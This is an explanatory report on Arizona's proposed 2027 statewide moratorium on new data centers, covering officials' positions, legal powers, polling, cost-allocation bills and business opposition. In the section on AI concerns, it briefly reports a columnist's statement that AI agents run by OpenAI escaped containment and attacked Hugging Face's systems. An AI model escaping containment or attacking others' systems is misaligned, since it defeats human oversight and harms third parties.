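# The proposed moratorium on new data centers in Arizona in 2027

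## Who called for a moratorium and what they asked for

The proposed moratorium would temporarily stop new data centers from being approved or built anywhere in Arizona. Attorney General Kris Mayes, a Democrat, first asked for it in August 2026, and she wants the state legislature to consider it in the session that opens in January 2027. No bill text was public as of 6 December 2026, but Mayes said on 3 December that her office would help write a bill. Governor Katie Hobbs, also a Democrat, said in September that a statewide moratorium was not the answer. The Democrats who will lead the two legislative chambers have neither adopted the idea nor ruled it out. On 9 December, a county commission in the rural southeast will vote on the largest data center application Arizona has seen, after the county refused Mayes's request for a delay.

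A data center is a large building full of computers that store data and run online services, including artificial intelligence. Junie Joseph, a Colorado legislator who is drafting a moratorium for that state, described very large, or "hyperscale", data centers as ones that can need hundreds of megawatts of electricity, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026). A megawatt is a measure of the rate of electricity use. SpaceX, Elon Musk's aerospace company, has an application before Cochise County to build a $50 billion complex near the town of Willcox that would draw 6,000 megawatts. KJZZ's *Arizona AG asks Cochise County supervisors to delay vote* (2026) compared that with this year's record peak demand from all customers of the utility Arizona Public Service, which was 9,164 megawatts.

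Counts of Arizona's data centers vary by source and by what is included. In July, Hobbs said 98 were operating and 86 more were planned or under construction, as ABC15 reported in *Why Arizona has frozen state tax breaks for data centers*. The total of 184 is consistent with the "more than 180" that Mayes now uses for centers at any of these stages. Bisnow's *Arizona AG calls for data center pause as backlash in Phoenix persists* put the number at 160, including 149 in Phoenix. Some of the gap between 98 and 160 may exist because some people count a campus with several buildings as one data center, while others count each building.

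The figure of "more than 100 data centers in the pipeline" probably comes from 107 applications for a state tax break that the Arizona Commerce Authority approved after a rush this summer. Alaina Mencinger, who covers energy for *The Arizona Republic*, pointed out in KJZZ's *Did Arizona's moratorium on data center tax breaks backfire?* (2026) that 107 approvals do not mean 107 new data centers. Many came from existing projects that may add a building, and nobody knows how many of the rest will go ahead.

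### From August to December

Mayes made her call on 31 August, two months before an election in which she was seeking a second term. She cited rising power bills and a deep cut to Arizona's share of the Colorado River. In her office's press release, *Attorney General Mayes Calls for Statewide Pause on Data Centers*, she asked for a pause on approving and building new data centers, "particularly hyperscale AI projects". She urged lawmakers and Hobbs to pass a law that would halt approvals until Arizona had a plan to manage the industry's growth.

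That wording leaves the scope and length of the pause open. A project that has its permits but has not broken ground could proceed under a halt to approvals, but not under a halt to construction. The word "particularly" suggests, but does not establish, that the pause would also cover smaller data centers. The moratorium would last until the plan is finished, even if that took three years, because it has no fixed end date.

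Mayes was the first statewide elected official to call for a moratorium, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *To build or not to build?* (2026). Few other candidates followed her. Hobbs promised to end the tax break for data centers but did not call for a pause on building. Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill, the Democrats running for the board that regulates private utilities, promised strict rules but had not joined the call by early September. Republican Sine Kerr, the running mate of Hobbs's opponent Andy Biggs, said their ticket would not support an outright moratorium and would rather leave the decision to local communities. A coalition of progressive groups sided with Mayes, while the Arizona Chamber of Commerce & Industry responded by mockingly challenging data center opponents to give up every cloud service.

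Republicans controlled both chambers of the legislature at the time, so the proposal was unlikely to pass. In *Kris Mayes calls for no new AI data centers*, MacDonald-Evoy (2026) expected it to face difficulty there, where House leaders had spent several years on bills to help data centers get power.

The election of 3 November changed that. Hobbs and Mayes both won second terms, with Mayes defeating Warren Petersen, the Republican president of the state Senate. By 6 November the Associated Press had called enough races to show that both chambers had flipped. The Los Angeles Times article *Democrats win the Arizona House, Senate and governor’s office* reported that this gave Democrats control of the governorship and both legislative chambers for the first time since 1966. Democrats will hold 20 of the 30 Senate seats, and Republicans are down to 23 of the 60 House seats.

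On the same day, the incoming Democratic majorities picked Priya Sundareshan of Tucson as the next Senate president and Oscar De Los Santos, whose district is in Phoenix, as House speaker. The full House has to confirm De Los Santos in January. His challenger, Janeen Connolly, wanted to move more gradually. In KJZZ's *Democrats will control the AZ Legislature* (2026), the veteran statehouse reporter Howie Fischer interpreted the result as a vote by members who had waited since 1966 and did not want to wait longer.

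KJZZ's *Democrats win control of Arizona House, Senate and Governor’s Office* (2026) reports that on 6 November the new leaders named the cost of living, water, public education and limits on the state's school voucher program as their priorities. A moratorium was not among them, and data centers came up only once, when Sundareshan listed bills that Republicans had let die and Democrats could revive. One of those bills would stop utilities from shifting the cost of powering data centers onto other customers.

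Reporters asked about the moratorium at a Capitol event on 10 November. "I don't call it a non-starter," Sundareshan said, according to ABC15, adding that the Senate would consider every proposal. De Los Santos said there was broad agreement that data centers should not take the state's water, raise its energy costs or collect tax credits, but he did not list a halt to building among the points of agreement. He was confident that both chambers and the governor could reach a deal.

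Three days later, the news service The Center Square reported that Arizona Democrats were calling for a moratorium in 2027. On 29 November, KJZZ's *Arizona Democrats single out affordability, data center regulation as top priorities* described the party's agenda. In it, Sundareshan talked about a law to make data centers and other large users of electricity pay for the infrastructure they need. The article did not mention the moratorium.

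Mayes raised the idea of a moratorium again on 3 December, at a town hall her office organized a few miles from the SpaceX site. "We will be helping with the drafting of it," she said of a moratorium bill, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *At Cochise town hall, Mayes says she'll help write a bill* (2026). She said that someone, whom she did not name, would propose the bill in the coming session, that she would support it, and that she hoped the governor would sign it. She told a supporter of the SpaceX project that she was "not flatly opposed to data centers". She also promised a list of principles for how Arizona should handle data center proposals, including that residents should get to vote on them, which would require a new state law.

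So the most definite commitment to a bill comes from an official who has no vote in the legislature.

### Which office can do what

Only the legislature can pass a statewide moratorium, and the governor can sign or veto it. In her first term, Hobbs vetoed more than 540 measures from the Republican-led legislature. She has said that a moratorium is the wrong approach, but that does not necessarily mean she would veto a bill from her own party.

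Attorney General Mayes enforces existing law, mostly by going to court. She cannot order a moratorium, as the Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* noted in November. Her office has concluded that it can sue individual data centers as a public nuisance, an activity that unreasonably harms a community's health, comfort or property and that a court can stop. She can also challenge other agencies. She has asked a court to overturn the approval of a power agreement for Project Blue, a data center near Tucson, arguing that the agreement lets the utility and the developer set rates between themselves. Her office's *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval* argues that under the state constitution only the Arizona Corporation Commission can set rates.

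The Arizona Corporation Commission's five elected members regulate the state's private utilities. They set the utilities' rates and review their contracts to supply data centers, which gives them influence over the industry that does not depend on the governor. Pratte and Hill won seats in November on what had been an all-Republican commission. Mayes, a former commissioner, told the town hall that questions about the SpaceX project's power might come before the commission.

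Cities and counties decide land use, and that decision usually comes first for any particular project. The attorney general can do little about it, as the SpaceX case shows. On 19 November, Mayes asked the Cochise County supervisors in a letter to postpone their vote until state and federal agencies had studied the effects on the grid and the water supply. All three supervisors refused in a letter of 1 December. They argued that her request had the order backwards, because SpaceX would have to pay for studies for state and federal review before it knew whether the county would allow the project. They also accused her of meddling and reminded her that she had lost the county by more than 10 percentage points, as KJZZ reported in *Cochise County supervisors reject AG Mayes' request to delay SpaceX data center* (2026).

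The county's planning and zoning commission votes on 9 December. A yes vote would approve the use of the land, but SpaceX would still need state and federal permits. Mayes does not dispute the county's authority. At the town hall, she said that she did not have more power than Frank Antenori, the chairman of the supervisors, "especially on the front end". When a resident told her that state law leaves land-use decisions to counties, she agreed and added that the state still enforces all its other laws.

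Local governments can use the same authority to reject data centers. Earlier this year, Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, adopted its own three-month moratorium on new data center permits. A statewide moratorium, however, would take the decision away from counties that want to allow data centers. Cochise County appears to be one of these, since its supervisors' letter praised the construction jobs that SpaceX has promised.

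### Did "Arizona Democrats" call for a moratorium?

The belief that the Democratic Party as a whole wants a moratorium seems to rest in large part on a Center Square report, *Arizona Democrats Call For Data Center Moratorium In 2027* (Boan, 2026). Boan wrote that Democrats had "set their sights on their first major policy goal", a moratorium on data center development. According to Boan, Mayes and representatives of Hobbs and Sundareshan said on 12 November that the legislature would tackle it in January.

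The quotations underneath do not support this, except for Mayes's. Sundareshan said that a moratorium lasting until lawmakers could work out water and energy requirements "may well be one way to go", and that she was glad Mayes had started the conversation. Two days earlier, she had also told reporters that the idea was worth considering. Later in the piece, she said Democrats knew they had to act on data centers in 2027, but she did not say that the action would be a moratorium.

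The governor's communications director, Christian Slater, promised guardrails to keep data centers from raising energy costs or pumping water unchecked, and said the governor would listen to communities worried about them. He also said Democrats would try to make the "moratorium" on tax breaks permanent. In the remarks Boan quoted, he did not support a halt to building.

Other journalists who covered the same people in the same days saw a disagreement. ABC15 wrote on 10 November that the question could test Democratic unity. Priest (2026), in *Data center regulation could be first test of Arizona’s new Democratic trifecta*, expected early friction over it, and the *Arizona Daily Star* wrote that supporters of a moratorium might face a battle within their own party. The *Star* also quoted Democrats as saying that a moratorium was "absolutely on the table", so Boan did not invent the interest.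 A fair headline would have been that Democrats plan to regulate data centers in 2027 and that their attorney general wants a moratorium. It would not have implied that the governor had changed her position since September.

The term "data center moratorium" is confusing because, for most of 2026, it referred in Arizona to the state budget's three-year stop on new sales-tax exemptions for data centers. That freeze makes a data center more expensive for its owner but does not stop anyone from building one.

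Politicians and reporters of all kinds used "moratorium" to mean the freeze on data center tax breaks. When the budget deal came out in June, Bloomberg Government's *Arizona Weighs Data Center Tax Break Pause* (2026) called the freeze a proposed moratorium. De Los Santos called it the longest moratorium in the nation, according to The Copper Courier's *Arizona lawmakers just passed 3-year freeze on data center tax breaks*. The most confusing example is a commentary by Democratic legislator Junelle Cavero, *Arizona’s data center moratorium is only the beginning* (2026). Its headline reads as if the state had already stopped construction, but the text is about tax incentives. Hobbs distinguished the tax break freeze from a halt to construction, saying in July, "Nobody's talking about a moratorium on data centers themselves." About eight weeks later, people were talking about one.

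By November, people were using "moratorium" to mean either the tax-break freeze or a halt to building, sometimes using both meanings in the same statement. John Kavanagh, who will lead the Senate's Republican minority, told The Center Square that the moratorium the governor had ordered was so badly worded that more than 100 data centers were already in the pipeline. He was referring to the tax-break freeze and the rush of applications before it. In the next sentence, as Boan quoted him, he said it would be a mistake "to declare a moratorium on them", meaning a halt to building. A reader who confuses the two will conclude that Hobbs has already imposed the building halt she says she doesn't want. Slater's promise to make the tax-break "moratorium" permanent could likewise be misread as support for Mayes. That may be how the headline came about, but this is a guess.

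Boan also wrongly dated the freeze to "last year". Hobbs signed the budget that contains it on 13 June 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The state received 113 applications for the exemption in the last two weeks of June, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona's pause on data center tax breaks prompts rush before deadline*. It had approved 83 in the previous thirteen years.

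## The case for a statewide moratorium

Supporters of a moratorium argue that Arizona is approving data centers without knowing whether it has the power and water to run them. Mayes made this point to Boan in November about the SpaceX complex and a data center planned for the Ahwatukee area of Phoenix. She called the situation "literally madness" and wanted no new data centers "until we get our hands on whether we have the power" to serve them.

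That argument is conditional, since building could start again if the state found that it had enough power and water. This fits her remark in December that she was not flatly opposed to data centers. Some of her campaign language was less conditional. Talking Points Memo's *'We Don't Have the Water for It'* ran the line "We Don't Need Fifty More Data Centers" above its account of her last weeks on the trail. Boan reported that she would do everything in her power to cull the more than 100 data centers in the pipeline. If a plan showed that Arizona had enough power and water for fifty more, she would have to choose between these positions.

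### Who else supports it

Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill were saying they supported a moratorium by the time they won their seats on the Corporation Commission, according to *Democrats Just Regained a Say in Arizona's Power Bills* (Lange, 2026). Hill told Yellow Sheet Report, an Arizona political tipsheet, that the commission "might not be able to implement a pause" but could be a "clearinghouse for information". That role would be modest but useful if the complaint is that nobody knows how much power data centers will need. Republicans will still hold three of the five seats, so Hill and Pratte would need at least one Republican vote even to have the commission collect and share information.

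ABC15's *How data centers could test Arizona Democrats' unity* mentioned the coalition of progressive groups that joined Mayes but did not name a member or describe any demand beyond the moratorium. An obvious candidate is Living United for Change in Arizona (LUCHA), a community organizing group that campaigned for the tax-break freeze. In a Talking Points Memo essay, *From Arizona to the Nation, Data Centers Are Becoming a Test*, LUCHA objected that families hear there is no money for schools or housing while billion-dollar companies get tax breaks and use the state's water and power. The essay mentions construction moratoriums elsewhere with approval but does not ask for one in Arizona.

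The online petition *Pause New Data Center Approvals in Arizona* calls for a statewide moratorium. It repeats Mayes's demand for a halt until the state has a plan to protect its water and power, and describes the pause as common sense rather than "an anti-technology stance".

The Hualapai Tribe has already enacted a moratorium on hyperscale data centers on its Arizona reservation, as KUNC's *Hualapai Tribe enacts moratorium to halt 'irresponsible development of hyperscale data centers'* (2026) reported. The reservation covers nearly a million acres and borders the Colorado River for 108 miles. The tribal council called hyperscale data centers a "direct and severe threat" to its water, lands and way of life, and Chairman Duane Clarke said the tribe would stand with any community that opposed them.

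### Scarce power, scarce water and no total

On power, supporters of a moratorium can quote Kevin Thompson, a Republican commissioner who opposes one, favors data center growth, and lost his seat in November. Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026) reported in June that Thompson said Arizona's utilities had four to five years to double what they had taken more than a century to build. On water, Mayes pointed to the federal government's cut of almost 30% in Arizona's Colorado River supply. The Arizona Attorney General's Office added that Wall Street firms want to ship groundwater from rural La Paz County to Phoenix, against the wishes of the county's residents. The office also attributed part of the utilities' recent rate requests to data centers and cited studies of data centers' water use and heat.

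The scarcity argument assumes that Arizona cannot expand its supplies in time, or cannot do so without burdening current residents. Thompson concluded from the same demand that the state should expand supply. He told a commission workshop in April that it was not realistic to "simply say no to new data centers", according to Arizona Capitol Times. Scarcity alone therefore does not justify a moratorium, because it is an equally good reason to build more power plants or raise prices.

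Cities and counties approve data centers one at a time, each looking at the project in front of it, so supporters of a moratorium argue that the state should step in. The petition states that "approving project after project without a plan" puts every household's bills at risk, including those far from any data center. A report from the Governor's Office of Resiliency lends this some support. According to Arizona Capitol Times, it found that the volume and scale of proposals had left communities "overwhelmed", and that state energy policy was out of touch with local conditions.

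A local government's decision about a data center can affect people who had no vote in it. In Page, near the Utah border, the city council agreed to sell 500 acres for what could become a $10 billion data center. The nearest Navajo community, the LeChee Chapter, unanimously passed a resolution against the sale, alleging that Page had not considered the risks to Navajo people. KUNC reported that the project still needs a feasibility study and that Page has not committed any city water to it.

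Local moratoriums do not solve this problem and may move it elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* argues in general terms that a new data center can raise bills across a utility's whole service region, and that a halt in one city can push developers into a neighboring area with weaker protections. Something similar happened in Tucson, which rejected Project Blue in 2025. The developers revised the plan and went ahead on the same property, which lies in unincorporated Pima County.

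The claim that nobody adds up the total is overstated for electricity. Arizona Public Service files a long-range resource plan with the Corporation Commission, and KJZZ's *Anger over energy costs, data centers may have propelled several Arizona Democrats* noted that the utility expected demand to double in its recent plan. But that plan covers only one utility. Salt River Project, the publicly owned utility that serves much of the Phoenix area, operates largely outside the commission's oversight, according to Lange. Utility plans also address how to meet demand, while the moratorium's supporters want someone to ask whether Arizona should meet it. The gap looks wider for water. During the 2026 session, environmental groups were still asking lawmakers for a basic requirement that data centers report their water use.

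### Why supporters do not want to wait for rules

Someone could accept everything so far and still let building continue while officials write a plan, which is close to Hobbs's position. A halt is justified only if the projects that go ahead in the meantime would do harm that the plan could not later repair, so the case for a moratorium depends most on this claim.

The developers of Project Eagle, for example, want to build three data centers of about 330,000 square feet each, with a power plant on the site, on land that Glendale, a city west of Phoenix, has considered annexing. At an August workshop on the annexation, council member Lauren Tolmachoff said that the developer already had a property right from the county and that "this data center is going to get built and developed" whatever the city did, according to ABC15's *Arizona AG calls for statewide pause on new data centers*. April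 Butler, who lives near the site and opposes the project, felt that the public process "got bypassed".

The example helps supporters by showing how early a local government can lose control of a project. It is also awkward for them, because if Tolmachoff was right about the developer's rights, stopping Project Eagle would require a halt to construction, not just to new approvals.

Some harms would also be harder for a later plan to repair than others. Officials cannot move a finished data center away from the houses beside it, and changing how it cools its computers would probably be expensive. They can, however, change what it pays for electricity. Arizona Public Service is seeking to raise rates by 45% or more for data centers and by 14% for homes, Lange reported. The case for pausing construction first is therefore stronger on location and water than on electricity bills, even though voters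 hear most about bills.

Recent experience also gives supporters reason to doubt that ordinary lawmaking will be fast enough. Legislators introduced 13 bills on data centers in 2026. Priest reports in *Legislature's data center conversations miss water angle* that the Democratic bills to limit daily water use had died by the middle of the session. Their failure is weaker evidence of what the next legislature will do, because Republicans controlled both chambers then and will control neither in January.

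The June rush to beat the tax-break freeze is better evidence. Sundareshan cited the last-minute approvals to Boan as a reason to act quickly. The same could happen with new rules on water or power, since a developer who expects stricter terms next year has good reason to seek approval this year. An immediate halt would prevent that, although developers have also had months of warning about the moratorium.

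Local governments have used short moratoriums for this purpose. Denton, Texas, recently adopted a 90-day moratorium to give its leaders time to strengthen the city's rules, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Mayes's proposal applies the same reasoning statewide, but it has no fixed end date, so ending the halt depends on the state finishing its plan. Legislators might not hurry to finish it if the halt is popular.

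### A say over AI

Mayes's stated reasons concern water, power and neighborhoods, but some Arizonans also worry about AI itself. AZ AI Agenda's *new moves in the data center dance* described residents at local fights over data centers as worried about electric bills or uneasy about "powering AI and bringing on an apocalypse".

Steller (2026), a columnist for the *Arizona Daily Star*, thought it fair to use moratoriums on data centers to slow the rush to build AI and set new rules. He agreed with the Arizona Chamber of Commerce & Industry that daily life runs on data centers, but he thought much of the opposition was about that rush and a feeling of losing control. By his count, AI had already eliminated about 93,000 jobs nationwide this year. Over the summer, AI agents run by OpenAI had escaped containment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He did not expect the companies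 to slow down on their own, or the Trump administration to make them. The public has little voice in any of this, he wrote, except that the companies need places to build, which makes data centers "a pinch point" where the industry does not "hold all the cards".

Steller seems right about where ordinary people have leverage. A county board can refuse a building permit even though it cannot regulate an AI model. It is much more doubtful that one state can use that leverage to change the course of AI, since a company that cannot build in Arizona can try Texas. Steller wrote about Americans in general, and his argument works better at that scale. In June, more than 500 organizations made a similar case to Congress, asking for a national moratorium on approving and building data centers until adequate regulations were in place. Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI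 Data Centers* reported that their letter listed lost jobs and economic concentration alongside energy and water.

Concern about AI also fits poorly with how Mayes framed her proposal. Her moratorium would end once there is a plan for water and power. Such a plan would not address layoffs or runaway AI agents, so people who support a halt because of those concerns would have little reason to let it end.

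Steller noticed another motive, which Mayes had not mentioned. She was running for re-election, and opposition to local data centers is popular with voters of both parties.

### Do voters want a moratorium?

Most Arizona voters oppose building more large data centers. The most detailed poll is Noble Predictive Insights' *Arizona Voters Want the Brakes Put on New Data Centers* (2026), which surveyed 1,040 registered voters through an opt-in online panel on 10–13 August, about three weeks before Mayes's call. The reported margin of error was about 3 points. Asked simply whether they supported building more large data centers, 57% were opposed, 30% were in favor and 13% were unsure. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 35% to 9%.

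The firm then asked voters to choose between two positions, each stated with reasons. Sixty-one percent said Arizona should limit data centers because of water use, electricity demand and infrastructure costs, while 18% said the state should encourage them for the investment and tax revenue. Majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (61%) and Republicans (54%) favored limits, and support was slightly higher in rural areas than in cities. Including reasons made a difference among Republicans, who had split 46% to 42% against new data centers when the question gave none.

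"Limit" could mean a moratorium, a cap on water use or a zoning rule, and Hobbs could agree with a limit. A survey by Equis, a voter research group, has the same ambiguity. Equis questioned more than 1,000 Arizona voters roughly two months before the election, and KJZZ reported that a broad majority supported limits on utility rate hikes and data center development. KJZZ did not give the percentages or the question wording.

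Voters share Mayes's worry about water. WRRC's *Water Supply Tops Arizona Voters' Concerns* reports that in a June telephone survey of 500 Arizona voters, 69% did not believe the state would have enough water over the long term, and 78% would limit new housing in areas without a guaranteed long-term supply. Voters who would accept such limits on housing might well accept them on data centers, though the published findings concern housing.

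The national CBS News exit poll in November found "big majorities" against having a data center in their own community, including most Republicans, though CBS News gave no percentages in that report. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and they opposed a local data center. Those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. That gives Steller's reading some support. But the poll can't measure support for a statewide moratorium, because someone who opposes a data center nearby may still accept one in the next county.

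Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centers extends beyond people's own neighborhoods. In a national Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, which LUCHA cited in its essay for Talking Points Memo, 64% opposed the rapid pace of data center expansion and 57% opposed a data center in their own community.

Polls in other states that asked directly about a moratorium found majority support. In Oregon, 66% of respondents and 51% of Republicans supported temporarily blocking the construction of AI data centers (OPB, 2026). In New Jersey, 65% supported a temporary moratorium in a university poll sponsored by a union of heavy-equipment operators (Friedman, 2026, *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds*).

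Support for a moratorium falls sharply when voters can choose rules instead. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) asked 2,202 registered voters to choose between a moratorium on all new data centers and "clear rules", with transparency, community input and protection against higher bills. Rules won by 57% to 23%. The wording favored rules, since it listed their attractions and did not describe the moratorium as temporary. It also made voters choose between a halt and rules, whereas Mayes wants a halt followed by rules. Still, the result suggests that many people who support a moratorium would accept less. An Arizona poll with a plain yes-or-no question would probably find a majority for a temporary halt, but perhaps not a firm one.

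Election results also suggest public support for restricting data centers, but they are limited evidence of support for a statewide moratorium. On 3 November, communities across the country passed 43 of 44 measures to ban or pause data centers or related infrastructure above a certain size, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, but those voters were deciding about their own towns. Ohio's election for governor was closer to a statewide test. Amy Acton, who had backed a statewide moratorium, won, although voters choose a governor for many reasons. Arizona's results are also hard to interpret, because Mayes, Hill and Pratte all won, but so did Hobbs, who had opposed a moratorium.

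## The case for rules without a moratorium, and the case for continuing to build

Governor Hobbs and the Arizona Chamber of Commerce & Industry both oppose a moratorium, but for different reasons. Hobbs thinks data centers cause real problems and wants new laws to deal with them while building continues. The Chamber and its allies worry more about what Arizona would lose by stopping, and they think the state is already solving many of the problems. Hobbs's view matters more in January, because she can veto a bill.

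### Hobbs's record

Hobbs voted for the data center tax break in 2013 as a state senator, when it was part of a larger budget. By January 2026 she wanted to repeal it. She said in an interview published by the Arizona Daily Star that "the incentives have done their job" because Arizona had become one of the world's top two markets for data centers. She made the same case in her State of the State address and reminded lawmakers, "I voted for it," according to Axios' *Arizona lawmakers weigh ending tax break for data centers* (2026).

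She also proposed a fee on the water that data centers use. Neither measure would have stopped anyone from building. "We're not telling cities what they can or can't do," Hobbs said that month (Priest, 2026, *Legislature sees bipartisan support for new data center regulation*). She objected to subsidizing an industry that no longer needed the money, not to the industry itself. Her September rejection of a moratorium was therefore consistent with what she had said all year.

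Hobbs got a three-year freeze instead of a repeal, which would have needed a two-thirds majority, according to Axios. In July, her podium at the Capitol had a sign reading "People over data centers" (photograph in Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). She said the freeze would save $57 million and help pay for childcare, food aid and rural hospitals (Iversen, 2026, *Katie Hobbs*). That figure may have been optimistic. After the rush of applications in June, Sundareshan told ABC15 that the freeze "might not have yielded us as much as we were hoping for".

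Hobbs explained her objection to a moratorium at a press conference on 3 September, three days after Mayes's call. She said that there were "places where data centers make sense" and that they were an important part of the state's high-tech economy. Her conditions were that they operate sustainably, pay for themselves and not raise other people's utility costs, according to *Gov. Hobbs won't pause Arizona data center development* (2026). In October she predicted that the legislature would pass "a bipartisan bill" on data centers in 2027. Mayes had not given up on persuading the governor, saying "I'm going to lobby her" in ABC15's *'A very serious health concern'*.

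Since the election, Hobbs's aides have spoken for her on the subject. Her communications director promised guardrails on energy and water, and her press secretary, Liliana Soto, told ABC15 that the governor would "make sure data centers work for Arizonans". Neither aide repeated or withdrew her rejection of a moratorium. Her September statement is still the best guide to what she thinks, though her aides' vaguer language would make it easier for her to sign a narrow bill.

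A gap in Hobbs's position gives supporters of a halt their best argument. If data centers make sense in some places, they presumably don't in others, and she has not said who should keep them out of those. In September her spokesman gave Arizona Capitol Times three aims, none of which concerns location: end the tax break for good, charge data centers fairly for water, and stop them from pushing up utility bills. Hobbs could leave location to cities, as she suggested in January, but cities sometimes act too late. Phoenix changed its zoning rules for data centers in 2025, a year after it approved a hyperscale campus in Ahwatukee under rules that treated data centers much like offices.

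### Sundareshan and De Los Santos

The incoming legislative leaders began 2026 with positions close to Hobbs's. In February, Sundareshan told Deseret News (2026) about her bills to repeal the tax break, make data centers pay for upgrades to the energy system, monitor their energy and water use, and charge them a water fee. She wanted data centers to be a "net positive" for the places that host them, and did not propose a halt to construction. De Los Santos co-sponsored the repeal (Arizona Legislature, *data centers; tax relief; repeal*, 2026).

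Both have since moved toward Mayes, but only by refusing to rule out a moratorium. Sundareshan sees a moratorium as a way to get rules, so she would have reason to drop it if lawmakers could agree on them quickly. Keeping the option open may also help her in negotiations, because developers who fear a halt have more reason to accept strict rules, though she has not said that this is her plan.

Hobbs, Sundareshan and De Los Santos all want to repeal the tax break. If a repeal still needs two-thirds of each chamber, Democrats will have exactly enough votes in the Senate but will be three short in the House. Some Republicans might make up the difference. Representative Neal Carter sponsored a bill this year to close the program to new applicants, and Andy Biggs, who also voted for the tax break in 2013, promised during his campaign against Hobbs to repeal it. But Carter told Axios that two-thirds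 would be hard to reach.

The three of them and Mayes also agree that households should not pay for the power plants and lines that data centers need. Mayes has opposed double-digit rate increases sought by Arizona Public Service and Tucson Electric Power, according to ABC15. The one bill Democratic leaders have said they are planning is based on this shared aim.

### The bill to make large customers pay

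Sundareshan told KJZZ that the bill would codify the idea that data centers and other large-load customers (those whose demand is big enough to require new power plants or lines) should pay for their own infrastructure. She has not published a text for 2027, but her earlier bill, the Arizona Legislature's *large load customers; energy costs* (2026), is a likely model.

That bill set the threshold at 50 megawatts at a single site during peak demand. A customer above it would pay for the fuel, power plants and transmission lines that the utility would not have needed "but for" that customer's demand, and the utility could not pass those costs on to anyone else. The bill applied to factories, cryptocurrency mines, hydrogen plants and large buildings as well as data centers. It covered private utilities, through the Corporation Commission, and public ones such as Salt River Project.

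De Los Santos co-sponsored a narrower House bill, the Arizona Legislature's *energy costs; large data centers* (2026). It applied only to data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts, which would pay for energy costs "related to the operation" of the data center. Unlike Sundareshan's bill, it would not have covered a 75-megawatt data center or a 150-megawatt factory.

The "but for" test would be hard to apply. Salt River Project is building 12 gas turbines that will serve both data centers and the rest of the grid, Deseret News reported. Under Sundareshan's bill, someone would have to work out how many of the 12 the utility would have built anyway, and the bill did not include a method for doing so.

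Even so, a law like this would weaken the argument that only an immediate halt can prevent a rush for approvals, because Sundareshan's bill had no exemption for existing customers. A developer who hurried through approval would save nothing on electricity unless an existing contract with the utility protected the project. A rush would still be a problem for rules about where data centers can go, since those usually apply only to new projects.

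On 4 June Hobbs signed a weaker law, the Arizona Legislature's *utilities; high load factor customers* (2026), which lets the Corporation Commission set terms for some very large electricity users. The commission can require minimum bills, long contracts, collateral, exit terms and payments for new infrastructure, but it does not have to. Sundareshan's bill would have required it to make large customers pay. A mandatory law could face a legal challenge, because the state constitution gives the commission authority over rates. The Legislature seems to have had this in mind, since it added a finding that the June law does not set any rates.

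The June law also makes the larger utilities report twice a year on how many of these customers have asked to connect and how many have been connected. Cynthia Zwick, who directs the state office that represents residential utility customers, told Arizona Capitol Times that the backlash came from a lack of communication and factual information. The reports will start to provide that information, but they have to include only the number of customers, so ten requests for 50 megawatts each would count the same as ten for 1,000 megawatts each. Mayes will not be able to tell from the reports alone whether Arizona has enough power to serve these customers.

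Opponents of a moratorium mostly accept that large customers should pay their own way, and say that they already do. After a workshop in April, the Arizona Corporation Commission (2026) stated that existing policies had been "effective in protecting residential and small business customers from cost shifts". If so, the planned bill would change little, and the industry would have little reason to fight it. Democrats want a legal requirement because they doubt existing protections are enough. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and four other companies signed a voluntary federal "ratepayer protection pledge" in March, but Cronkite News (2026) found that the developers of Arizona's three largest data centers did not.

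### The Offline Pledge

The day after Mayes called for a moratorium, the Arizona Chamber responded with an "Offline Pledge" inviting supporters of a moratorium to give up social media, AI, streaming, online banking, GPS navigation, telehealth and other services that run on data centers. Courtney Coolidge, the Chamber's executive vice president, said anyone who wants a moratorium on data centers should be willing "to give up all the modern conveniences they make possible" (Arizona Chamber of Commerce, *Arizona Chamber introduces 'Arizona Offline Pledge' amid calls for data center moratorium*, 2026). Warren Petersen made a similar argument in his debate with Mayes, telling voters that if they liked their phones and computers, they probably thought data centers were important.

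This is fair enough as satire, but it does not describe what Mayes asked for, which is a pause on new data centers. Existing ones would keep running, so people who took the pledge would give up services that a moratorium would not take away. Many of those services can also run on computers in another state.

Coolidge made a better version of the argument to Arizona Capitol Times, saying that everyone wants the benefits of the digital economy and those benefits require infrastructure. If demand for computing keeps growing, somebody has to build more data centers somewhere. That is a good argument against stopping construction everywhere and forever, but a much weaker one against a temporary stop in one state. It also does not establish how many of the new data centers Arizona should host, or address the columnist Tim Steller's point that much of the opposition is about AI, not online banking.

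The Chamber's position was more moderate than its pledge suggested. In the same release it called for "serious conversations" about where and how data centers are developed, and Coolidge said she wasn't suggesting that one belonged on every corner. She complained to Arizona Capitol Times about hysteria on both sides, "build everything" and "build nothing", and said she expected serious policy to come from the middle after the election. President Trump was closer to "build everything". On the day of Mayes's call, he posted that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

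### Defense

John Kavanagh, the incoming leader of the Senate Republicans, told Boan that a moratorium would be a mistake because "we really need them, not only for defense" but for everyday computing. In June, he had said that data centers were great for economic development and national security (Arizona Globe, *Kavanagh Defends Data Center Tax-Break Freeze in Budget Deal*, 2026). ABC15 reported that a coalition of 65 business and industry leaders also mentioned national security in a letter to Hobbs about the tax break.

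This argument needs more detail than its supporters have given. Kavanagh did not name a military program that depends on new data centers in Arizona. The armed forces use a lot of computing, but that is a reason to have data centers in the United States, not necessarily in Arizona, and a state bill could exempt any that the military needs there. The argument would be stronger against a national moratorium. April Butler, the Glendale resident fighting Project Eagle, even sees the military as a reason not to build, because she worries that the project would be too close to Luke Air Force Base.

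Kavanagh also expected a moratorium to make little difference, because the state can't stop the projects already in the pipeline. That is hard to reconcile with his view that it would damage defense and phone service, since a halt that stopped almost nothing would do little damage to either. He could answer that the damage would come later, once those projects were finished, but a temporary halt might be over by then.

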